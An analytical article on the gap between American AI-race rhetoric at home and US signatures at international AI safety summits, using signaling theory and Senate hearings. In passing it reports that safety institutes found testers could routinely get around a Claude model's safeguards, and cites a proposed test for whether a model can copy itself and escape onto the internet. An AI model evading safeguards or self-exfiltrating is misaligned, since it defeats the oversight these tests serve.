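# American AI race rhetoric at home and United States conduct at AI safety summits

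## The summits, the speakers and the question of sincerity

Governments have met at four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023, and at each one many of them signed a joint statement. The United States signed at three of the summits and refused to sign in Paris in February 2025. Over the same years, American officials, lawmakers and company heads told audiences at home that the country was in a race with China to build the most capable AI and had to win.

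In one week of November 2024, US government bodies called both for racing to build advanced AI and for caution. On November 19, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, delivered its yearly recommendations. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the project that built the first atomic bombs, to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. The next day, the Departments of Commerce and State opened a two-day meeting in San Francisco, the first of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the gathering that advancing AI was right, but that advancing "as quickly as possible, just because we can"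 was not smart, TIME reported.

The timing looks like a coincidence. The Commission reports to Congress every year, and this report's text was current only to 11 October. The San Francisco dates had been public since 18 September, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the American institute, posted a joint announcement by Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken (2024).

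The results of the San Francisco meeting were technical and fairly modest. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), the network had ten founding members (nine countries and the European Union) and was chaired by the United States. China was not a member. The ten agreed on a mission statement and a shared basis for assessing risks. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had led a joint testing trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Governments and foundations committed a little over $11 million, including $3.8 million from the American aid agency, USAID, mainly for research on synthetic content such as faked images and impersonation. None of these measures limited what any member's companies could build or release.

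The race rhetoric was not confined to Tuesday, as the contest with China also came up in San Francisco on Wednesday. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, sent recorded remarks about keeping the Chinese Communist Party from writing "the rules of the road." Raimondo had used the same phrase in September, when she wanted those rules to rest on safety, security and trust. NIST also announced a taskforce to test models for national security dangers, and listed American leadership in AI development among the taskforce's purposes. That same Wednesday, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a reasoning model, which TIME described as probably the first to rival OpenAI's o1.

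A government can want to be first in AI and also want somebody to check whether its models could help people make biological weapons, so talk of a race at home does not prove that the safety commitments it signs abroad are insincere. Raimondo argued that the two aims support each other, because safety breeds trust and trust speeds adoption. If she was right, an official could give a speech about racing and a speech about safety in the same week and mean both. The aims conflict only where safety would require going slower or giving up a lead, so a government's sincerity can be judged by what it does in those cases.

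### Four summits, and a fifth to come

| Summit | Dates | Host | Main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-chair | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed both | Signed neither |
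| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Did not sign | Signed |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | Signed | Signed |

Bletchley is the simplest case. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. New Zealand joined almost a year later.

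At Seoul, leaders and ministers agreed to separate texts. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent on safety science. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted a longer statement. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all the texts and lists who adopted them. The United States is on every list. China is on none, but Chinese officials, academics and companies took part in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

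In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories to the Paris statement. The United Kingdom also declined to sign, for reasons of its own. The signatory list in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is loosely compiled. Its 73 numbered entries include Estonia twice and mix countries such as France and China with the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po.

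Counts of signatories to the New Delhi declaration vary because countries kept signing. By Saturday 21 February, 86 countries and two international organizations had signed, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala followed within days, bringing the total to 91 countries and organizations in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The reported dates also vary. The Indian government gives 18 and 19 February in Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), while Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, described a five-day event whose declaration came out late on the Saturday.

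The United States and China have each signed at three of the four summits. Both signed at Bletchley and in New Delhi, but China did not sign in Seoul and the United States did not sign in Paris. Counting signatures therefore does not show which country is more committed to AI safety.

The summits also changed in kind, so a government with no interest in safety had much less to object to when signing in New Delhi in 2026 than at Bletchley. Britain limited Bletchley to 100 people from 30 countries and kept the agenda to safety. Paris drew more than 1,000 participants, and CSIS saw a deliberate turn there toward investment and adoption. India opened its summit to 300,000 people, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by attendees, called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

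Geneva will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) records that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the summit during the New Delhi meeting. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is helping to shape the program. President Trump's term runs until January 2029, so the American delegation in Geneva will answer to the same administration that refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi.

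### Who can commit the United States

Under the Constitution, the president conducts foreign relations, and delegations to summits act on the president's authority. A treaty also needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, but none of the summit statements went to the Senate. They are political declarations, which a delegation can accept on White House instructions and a later president can drop without anyone's approval. When a delegation "commits" the United States at one of these meetings, it puts only the administration's name and reputation behind the text.

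Vice President JD Vance spoke for the administration in Paris. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the main American speech and said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration. Both the speech and the endorsement were official, so neither can be dismissed as the opinion of someone without authority.

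A member of Congress has no such standing. Even Schumer, who led the Senate majority in November 2024, could not promise a foreign government anything. But Congress as a whole writes the laws and approves spending. A senator's speech about beating China is therefore poor evidence of what the United States has promised, but better evidence of what Congress might fund or block.

The Commission is further removed from power. Congress created it in 2000 to "monitor, investigate, and report" on the security implications of trade with China, and its 32 recommendations in 2024 were proposals that Congress was free to ignore. A foreign ministry would have been wrong to read the AGI recommendation as a statement of American policy. But all 12 members of the bipartisan panel approved the report that called for a race to AGI, which suggests the idea had become fairly ordinary in Washington.

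Company heads cannot commit the American government either, although they control the models that the governments were discussing. On a panel in San Francisco, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supported mandatory testing of advanced systems. He could promise to submit Anthropic's models, but only lawmakers or regulators could make testing compulsory for his competitors. In Seoul, 16 technology companies signed a separate set of safety commitments, which do not bind the American government.

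The American record is also hard to treat as one country's position because it spans two administrations. Joe Biden's administration signed at Bletchley and in Seoul, while Donald Trump's refused in Paris but signed in New Delhi. The San Francisco meeting took place two weeks after Trump won the 2024 election, when Raimondo had about two months left in office, and TIME noted that nobody knew what the result would mean for the American safety institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and Brookings reported in March 2026 that it was still convening an international network of safety institutes.

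Raimondo urged care in 2024 and Vance mocked it in 2025, most likely because an election had changed the administration in between. To show that an administration did not mean what it signed, a critic therefore has to compare its signature with its own words and conduct.

### Terms for the two messages

The *domestic message* is what American officials, lawmakers or companies say about AI to American audiences. The *summit message* is what the United States says or signs about AI at international meetings. One event can include both messages, as happened in San Francisco.

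*Race rhetoric* is language that presents AI as a contest with a winner, usually against China. The Commission's call for "racing to and acquiring" AGI is a direct example. The goal is less definite than the wording suggests, because the Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, then added that they would outdo the sharpest minds at every task. Many researchers would call systems that meet the second description superintelligence, and a country could build systems that meet only the first.

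*Restraint* means accepting limits on one's own AI development or use, alone or by agreement. Testing counts as restraint only if somebody is prepared to hold a model back when the results are bad. In the week of the San Francisco meeting, the American and British institutes shared preliminary findings on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. Both institutes had found that testers could routinely get around the model's safeguards.

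*Export controls* are United States rules that limit foreign sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools, chiefly to China. They have been central to American AI policy since October 2022, and the Commission wanted stricter enforcement. Although they reduce American chip companies' sales, they are not restraint in the sense above, because they aim to slow China's AI development rather than America's.

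*Cheap talk* is a statement that a speaker can make as easily when it is false as when it is true. A *costly signal* is an act or commitment whose consequences a government would not accept unless it meant what it said. At first inspection, the summit signatures look like cheap talk, because the texts are nonbinding and countries have joined days or months after the summits ended, with no visible penalty. The refusal to sign in Paris is harder to classify, because signing would have been easier and the administration probably lost some goodwill by refusing.

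## How to test whether a government means what it says abroad

A government that signs safety statements abroad while telling voters it must win a race may be deceiving foreigners, its voters or neither. Its words alone don't show which, so an outsider has to ask how likely a government with different intentions would have been to say and do the same things. Political scientists and economists developed ways to approach this question long before the first AI summit, mostly while studying arms, trade and war.

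### Two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes three leaders' promises at a 1978 summit in Bonn that looked hard to keep. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output. President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, pledged to aim for 7 percent growth. Nobody could enforce these promises, and the Germans and Japanese carried out theirs more than six months before Carter acted on oil. Carter could have accepted their concessions and done nothing, but American oil prices rose to world levels by October 1981, a little later than promised.

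The leaders' statements at home poorly predicted what they would do. Schmidt posed as reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he "let himself be pushed" into a policy he already wanted. Anyone who compared his domestic message with his signature would have expected Germany to back out.

Putnam argues that a national leader negotiates at two tables at once, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, party figures, agencies and interest groups. An agreement has to be acceptable at both, and Putnam calls the set of agreements that a leader's own side would accept the "win-set". He uses "ratification" for any domestic decision that an agreement needs, formal or informal. In that sense, even the AI summit texts, which never went to the Senate, need ratification to have any effect, because Congress has to fund testing and agencies have to carry it out.

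A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can plead that people at home would never accept more. So a leader who privately favors a deal may still welcome hard-line talk at home. But Putnam warned that rallying constituents, for example with talk of a "missile gap", may permanently change their attitudes and prevent a later compromise. Race rhetoric that began as a bargaining device could likewise become a real constraint.

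Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which the leader wants to keep the promise but cannot get it approved at home. The Kennedy Round of trade talks produced an involuntary defection when American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports known as the American Selling Price and Congress would not ratify the change. Outsiders often struggle to tell the two kinds apart, and a leader who has changed course has good reason to blame the legislature. Foreigners may already discount American promises on such grounds. Public polarization undermines trust in the United States whichever party holds power, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*.

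A gap between the domestic message and the summit message is weak evidence of bad faith. Putnam thought that domestic and foreign players would tolerate some differences in rhetoric, but that "in the end either energy prices rise or they don't." A critic of an AI summit statement needs a similarly observable outcome to check it against.

### What makes a signal believable

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. Signals are statements or acts whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, so a deceptive government can send them as easily as an honest one. Indices are statements or acts that observers believe are tied to a government's real abilities or intentions, which makes them harder to fake. A summit communiqué is a signal, while the staffing of a testing institute is closer to an index. A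 government may still try to manipulate an index if it knows others are watching it.

Later work focused on costly signals. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways leaders can send them. They can sink costs by spending money at the outset on something such as mobilizing troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that would hurt them politically if they broke it. That political damage is called an audience cost. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because any leader who creates the costs also follows through. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing becomes possible again once a model recognizes that mobilization both costs money whatever happens and raises the chance of winning a war. A costly signal is therefore strong evidence of intent, but not proof.

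In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two mechanisms by asking when the sender incurs the cost of a signal and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

| Mechanism | How the cost works | What it might look like in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Paid now, whatever happens | Building a secure laboratory for testing models |
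| Reducible costs | Paid now, but recoverable if the sender follows through | Buying equipment that earns its price back only if joint testing goes ahead |
| Installment costs | Paid later, whatever happens | Committing to staff a testing institute for ten years |
| Tied hands | Paid later, only if the sender backs down | A president's public promise to block any model that fails a set test |

Quek then ran experiments on how much each mechanism improved credibility. For three of the four, only a high cost improved credibility, while reducible costs improved it even when they were low. If governments judge one another as Quek's subjects judged the senders, the roughly $11 million that governments and foundations pledged at the San Francisco meeting in 2024 would have added very little credibility. Installment costs have a further weakness for safety institutes, because a later government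 may stop paying.

Words can also carry risks for the government that uses them, because of how other states react. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) showed that "cheap talk" between adversaries can change beliefs about intentions. States that come to see another state as hostile may arm, realign their alliances or even strike first, so a government has reason to avoid sounding hostile unless it has something to gain. Race rhetoric plausibly works the same way. An administration that hoped for mutual restraint would risk undermining that goal by announcing a race, because China might speed up in response.

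Market reactions offer another test. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that leaders can reveal a real intention to cooperate just by stating it, provided that companies under heavy competitive pressure make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. A summit statement would therefore be much more credible if it led chipmakers or data center builders to change their investment plans.

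### Why restraint is harder to promise than a fight

Scholars developed most of the theory of costly signals by studying threats, where a state wants others to believe it will fight. A safety statement is closer to reassurance, where a state wants others to believe it will not take advantage of them. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that costly signals can reassure a rival if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve mutual cooperation.

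An example with invented numbers shows why that condition matters. If a rival's trust is worth 5 to a government that wants lasting cooperation and 3 to one that plans to cheat, a gesture that means giving up 4 makes sense only for the honest government, so the rival can believe it. Either government would give up 1, so a gesture that small reveals nothing. If the rival's trust were worth 6 to the cheat, no gesture would work, because the cheat would make any sacrifice that the honest government would make.

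A signal's credibility therefore depends on what a dishonest sender stands to lose. An honest sender need not lose anything, as Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. A leader who threatens war and means it will never face the audience cost of backing down, but a bluffer risks it. Yoder doubts that leaders can often make a promise of restraint credible in the same way. Voters who distrust a rival are unlikely to punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to it, and in the experiments Yoder cites, audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. An American president who promised Beijing restraint on AI and then broke the promise might face little punishment at home, especially after years of race rhetoric.

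Other gestures of reassurance tend to hurt honest governments as well as dishonest ones. A country that cuts its forces is more exposed to third parties, and a country that slowed its AI companies would be more exposed to other countries' AI companies. Honest governments therefore hesitate, which makes it easier for dishonest ones to get away with small gestures. Signing a summit statement is also closer to joining an international institution than to building and paying for one. Yoder considers joining a weaker sign of good intentions, since even a state that wants to overturn the rules may find it worthwhile to join.

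A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, so its cooperation is a poor guide to how it will act once it is strong. Similarly, a country that is behind in AI gives up little by calling for limits on the leader. The leader's acceptance of those limits would be better evidence that a government means what it says.

Domestic policy offers a partial way around these problems. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that a leader's choices at home can shape the leader's reputation abroad, perhaps as much as past foreign policy does. McManus and coauthors later argued that domestic choices are often more useful than arms cuts for building trust between rivals, because they give evidence of intentions without leaving the country open to exploitation, according to the summary in Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*. A law requiring American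 companies to test their own models could build trust in this way if it gave foreigners evidence of the government's wider aims without making the United States depend on China's good behavior.

Demanding binding commitments as proof of sincerity may be asking too much, though. Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states avoid tying their hands, even though scholars since Thomas Schelling in the 1950s have described them as doing so constantly. Leaders prefer flexible commitments because a binding one might draw them into a war they would rather avoid. Reiter's evidence concerns military commitments, but the motive applies easily to AI. A government might sincerely want safe development and still refuse to bind itself to a pause it could regret.

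### One speaker, two audiences

None of this deals directly with a government that speaks to foreigners and its own people about the same subject. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, built the simplest model of that problem. One of their examples is a politician facing liberal and conservative constituents, but the model also fits AI summits well.

Suppose the government either would accept restraint on AI (state 1) or would not (state 2). The government knows which is true, but foreign governments and the home audience know only the probability of each. Each audience then chooses between an action that suits state 1 and one that suits state 2, and does well only if its action matches the true state. The government can make any claim, since claims carry no penalty, bind nobody and cannot be checked.

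The government's payoff is the sum of what it gets from the two audiences. Let v1 be what it gains in state 1 if foreign governments believe the truth rather than a lie, and v2 the same for state 2. Let w1 and w2 be the corresponding gains from the home audience. A negative number means that the government would do better if that audience believed the lie. An audience can trust the government only if the government has no reason to lie in either state, which gives three sets of conditions:

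- Private talk with foreign governments can be credible if v1 ≥ 0 and v2 ≥ 0.
- Private talk with the home audience can be credible if w1 ≥ 0 and w2 ≥ 0.
- Public talk to both can be credible if v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0.

A government with reason to be honest in private with each audience therefore also has reason to be honest in public. But a government can have reason to be honest in public even if it would be tempted to lie to one audience in private, because the gain from being honest with the other audience can outweigh that temptation. Two invented cases show how much public and private talk can differ.

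| | v1 | v2 | w1 | w2 | v1 + w1 | v2 + w2 | Private, to foreign governments | Private, to the home audience | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Not credible | Not credible | Credible |
| Case B | 2 | 1 | −3 | 2 | −1 | 3 | Credible | Not credible | Not credible |

In Case A, the government always wants foreigners to think it moderate and its own people to think it tough, so neither audience can trust what it tells them in private. A public statement reaches both audiences, so a claim that helps the government with one hurts it with the other. A government that would accept restraint gains 3 abroad by saying so and loses 1 at home. A government that would not accept restraint gains 2 at home by saying so and loses 1 abroad. Both types therefore do best by telling the truth in public, a result Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

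In Case B, a government's home audience would punish any sign of moderation. Foreign governments can believe what it tells them in private. Publicly admitting that it would accept restraint would gain it 2 abroad and lose it 3 at home, so in public it talks like a government that wants only to race. A government that does want only to race talks the same way, so foreign governments can't tell from public race rhetoric which kind they are hearing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They suggest summit meetings as an example, because if every negotiating statement were public, little might remain but "vacuous posturing".

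The speaker can do even better by staying vague. In Case A, this happens if, without further information, foreign governments would give the speaker the benefit of the doubt and the home audience would assume that it is racing. By staying vague, the speaker then gets 3 instead of 2 in state 1, and 2 instead of 1 in state 2, so it prefers vagueness whatever its intentions, even though an honest public statement would have been credible. A summit text loose enough for everyone to sign may serve this purpose.

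Foreign diplomats and American voters can easily find both the speeches officials give to Congress and those they give at summits. For anyone who follows both, the speeches work as one public message. The government would in effect be talking to each audience in private only if each heard just the speech meant for it. Officials who contradict themselves on the record therefore cannot expect an attentive foreign ministry to believe only the speech addressed to it.

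The model leaves out a good deal, including the speaker's reputation. It also assumes that neither audience cares what the other does, whereas China plainly cares what Congress funds. Its two states do not cover a government that would accept restraint only if China did too. Farrell and Gibbons note that with three states, a speaker may truthfully reveal one without distinguishing between the other two. Audiences can also always ignore the speaker, even when honest talk is possible. The basic idea has some laboratory support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that adding an audience changed how senders communicated with receivers.

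### Updating a belief

Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, how much a message should count depends on how much likelier it is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. In an example with invented figures, an observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that Washington would accept restraint on AI, and then sees three things.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if Washington would accept restraint | Chance if it would not | Revised probability that it would |
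|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.50 |
| Safety statement at a summit | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Race rhetoric at home | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| A costly act of restraint | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.81 |

For the summit statement, the observer multiplies 0.5 by 0.9 to get 0.45 and 0.5 by 0.7 to get 0.35, then divides 0.45 by their sum, 0.80, to get 0.56. Each later row starts from the result above it. The two kinds of talk nearly cancel out, because a government is fairly likely to produce both whether or not it is willing to accept restraint. The costly act moves the estimate much further, since an unwilling government would rarely perform it.

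If the observer looks for the costly act and finds none, the probability falls from 0.46 to 0.32. Reiter's argument suggests a smaller drop. Suppose that even a willing government would perform the act only 10 percent of the time, and an unwilling one 2 percent. Seeing the act would still raise the probability to 0.81, but not seeing it would lower the probability only to 0.44, because even willing governments would rarely perform it.

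The calculation treats the messages as independent, meaning that a summit statement does not make race rhetoric more or less likely once the government's real intentions are fixed. That assumption can mislead badly, because the same White House staff may draft both speeches, and an administration that has just signed a safety text may use race rhetoric at home to protect itself. If governments of both kinds did so 90 percent of the time after signing, the rhetoric would provide no further evidence of their intentions, and the estimate would stay at 0.56.

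Repetition causes the opposite error. An observer who counted three summit signatures as independent evidence would raise the probability that the government means what it says from 0.5 to 0.68 on nonbinding statements alone. If officials signed the later texts mainly because they or their predecessors had signed the first, most of that increase is unjustified.

### Five steps

The theory suggests a test that an outsider can apply to public records.

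1. Compare the same speaker, or at least the same institution. A president's summit signature belongs beside the president's own speeches and orders, and a senator's remarks belong beside that senator's votes.
2. Compare statements from the same period, since people may change their minds and elections change who is speaking.
3. Compare statements on the same subject. A speech about chip exports does not contradict a promise to test models for help with biological weapons. Yoder observes that a state may press a rival on one issue and reassure it on another at the same time, as the United States might do with China over Taiwan and trade rules.
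4. Look for costs. The useful question is what a government that did not mean the statement would have lost by making it or acting on it. Money, binding law, a delayed product or a quarrel with a powerful industry counts for more than a further signature.
5. Ask which audience the speaker most needed. A candidate who tells a hawkish crowd that the country must beat China has given away nothing. The same candidate telling that crowd to accept a limit on American AI would be taking a risk, and would deserve more belief.

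The first three steps test whether two statements contradict each other, and many alleged contradictions will turn out not to be real. The other two help decide which of two conflicting statements to believe. A speaker whose statements conflict has not necessarily lied to foreigners, since Schmidt's misleading statements were the ones he made at home.

### Where the test goes wrong

The most common mistake is to treat several speakers as one hypocrite. Putnam recommended writing "the state, they" instead of "the state, it", because central decision-makers disagree among themselves on nearly every important question. When the Commission called for a race to AGI and Raimondo urged care a day later, neither was being inconsistent, because they were different speakers. This excuse is weaker within a single administration, since a president appoints the cabinet and can correct it. If two of its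 senior officials contradict each other and the president lets the contradiction stand for months, an observer can learn something about the president.

A government may sincerely want both to win a race and to make AI safe, so critics also go wrong when they treat the two aims as opposites. If willing and unwilling governments are equally likely to talk about a race, such talk should not change the observer's estimate. The 0.6 and 0.9 in the example are based on the assumption that the two aims conflict to some extent, which anyone using figures like these has to defend.

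A government can be consistent at home and abroad without showing goodwill. An administration that rejects limits on AI at home and again at a summit passes every comparison in the first three steps. Vance's speech in Paris is the most obvious possible example. Foreign governments can believe such a speaker, but they learn that the speaker will not accept restraint. In Bonn, by contrast, Schmidt's public reluctance about the stimulus did not match his private view, and Germany still delivered it.

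## What Americans were told by Congress, the Commission and the White House

In May 2023, senators from both parties asked AI executives how the government should license their products. Two years later, senators asked executives how the United States could beat China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified both times, so the two hearings show fairly well how officials' message to Americans changed.

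### May 2023: licenses, lawsuits and a new agency

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the first hearing about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), many senators regretted that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time. Dick Durbin, chairman of the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them."

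The most far-reaching proposal came from a Republican, Lindsey Graham, who compared AI to nuclear power and wanted an agency that could give a company a license and take it away. Altman agreed. When another Republican, John Kennedy, pressed the witnesses for specific rules, Altman listed three:

- an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability
- tests that a model must pass before release, for example to check whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet
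- audits by independent experts.

Altman told a third senator, Jon Ossoff, that licenses could be required for models that use more than a set amount of computing power. He would have preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to help create new biological agents. A license that a regulator can withdraw is restraint in the strict sense, because the regulator could stop an American company from releasing a model.

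Not everyone wanted the agency. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, thought existing regulators could handle most of the work if Congress wrote rules for the riskiest uses of AI. Graham was incredulous. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, expected the companies to capture any agency that oversaw them, and preferred to let people harmed by AI sue. Blumenthal worried that the companies would outmaneuver a new agency if it lacked money and scientists. Hardly anyone in the room argued for leaving AI companies alone.

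Graham warned that no world organization would get AI right without dealing with China. When asked about the perils of an agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress," but he still wanted one.

Foreign competition became a stronger argument when Hawley asked about an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and the third witness, had signed it, but told Hawley that he cared more about delaying large-scale product releases until someone had checked the products. Altman opposed a fixed-length pause. So did Blumenthal, because "we have adversaries that are moving ahead", although he still wanted safeguards. In 2023, senators were already using foreign competition as an argument against a pause,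 though not against rules in general.

### May 2025: "Winning the AI Race"

The Senate Commerce Committee held the second hearing on May 8, 2025. The committee announced in *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) that the hearing would examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed innovation and "secure U.S. dominance." Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, opened by saying "America has to beat China in the AI race," according to the committee's transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He then offered a choice between American entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe."

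Cruz's main evidence was the internet. Congress regulated it lightly in the 1990s, and the American economy, about the size of Europe's in 1993, grew to be more than 50 percent larger than Europe's. But Cruz attributed that gap to shale oil and gas as well as technology, so it can't show what internet regulation cost Europe, let alone what AI regulation would cost the United States.

Besides licenses, Cruz objected to measures such as risk assessments, a testing regime to guard against discrimination, and government guidance documents, which he compared to something out of Orwell. He complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such ideas. *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he called standards a "code word for regulation."

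The senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, disagreed about methods. She wanted NIST to develop AI standards, and reminded Cruz that the committee had approved seven AI bills the year before, but they had stalled. She also objected to using export controls as something a president "whips out in trade negotiations". But she accepted the contest itself, and twice told the committee that she was "all for winning".

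Cantwell then asked each witness whether the country needed NIST to work on standards. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft all said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Altman, who had proposed a licensing agency in 2023, was now lukewarm about technical standards and answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Later in the hearing he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (Tech Policy Press, *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*). *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

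The way senators talked about Europe also changed. In 2023 Blumenthal noted that the European Parliament was already acting on AI and that Europe was ahead on social media, and he wanted the United States to take the lead in making rules. In 2025 Cruz used Europe as a warning, and Altman told him, "I do not want to live in Europe either."

The two hearings are an imperfect comparison, partly because control of the Senate passed from Democrats in 2023 to Republicans in 2025. The Judiciary Committee also tends to ask who is liable for harm, while the Commerce Committee tends to ask what industry needs, so some of the difference between Blumenthal's hearing and Cruz's would probably have appeared in any year. Altman's change is better evidence because he testified at both, although he could have sincerely changed his mind in two years.

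The political risk each speaker took also matters. A Republican chairman who opposes regulation and wants to beat China risks very little with his own party. Graham risked more in 2023 when he proposed a new federal agency with the power to put companies out of business.

### Counting the race

A crude count supports the impression that the rhetoric changed. In the nearly three hours of the 2023 hearing, speakers named China six times. Nobody described AI as a race between countries, and the only race mentioned was Blumenthal's "race to the bottom" among companies. In 2025 Cruz named China five times in his opening statement alone.

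Researchers have measured race language more systematically in the press. Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), in *RheFrameDetect*, built software to find passages that present AI as a competition between governments or companies. To train and test the software, annotators labeled news and analysis published between 2012 and 2019, following guidelines developed with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

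| Source | Articles discussing AI | Articles with competition language | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 3,496 | 249 | 7.1% |
| Defense One | 537 | 43 | 8.0% |
| Foreign Affairs | 55 | 1 | 1.8% |
| LexisNexis database | 9,984 | 649 | 6.5% |
| Total | 14,072 | 942 | 6.7% |

When two annotators read the same article, they agreed 97 percent of the time. But only about one article in fifteen contains the language, so even two people labeling at random at that rate would agree nearly nine times in ten.

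The figures probably overstate how often journalists wrote about a race between countries, because Ghosh and Loustaunau also counted rivalry between companies, such as the Chinese firm iFlyTek beating Facebook in speech-processing competitions. The researchers chose news partly because its structure is more consistent than that of speeches, and the articles predate ChatGPT. Their count is therefore a baseline for the years when AI was a specialist subject, and it doesn't measure how often senators talked about a race in 2023 or 2025.

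### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The call for a race to AGI came between the two hearings, in November 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put it first among the ten recommendations that it considered most important, out of 32 in all. Congress was to "establish and fund" the program and take two specific steps:

1. Give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with money to match, so that it could pay leading AI, cloud and data center companies to work at the pace that American leadership in AGI required.
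2. Direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two priority ratings under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders ahead of all others.

Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the Commission described a very large purchasing program, not a secret government laboratory. Private companies would do the work. The Commission named no sum and did not require that the system be tested or kept under control. The 12 commissioners voted unanimously for the whole document, which covered subjects from cheap online imports to Taiwan, so the vote does not show how strongly each of them felt about AGI.

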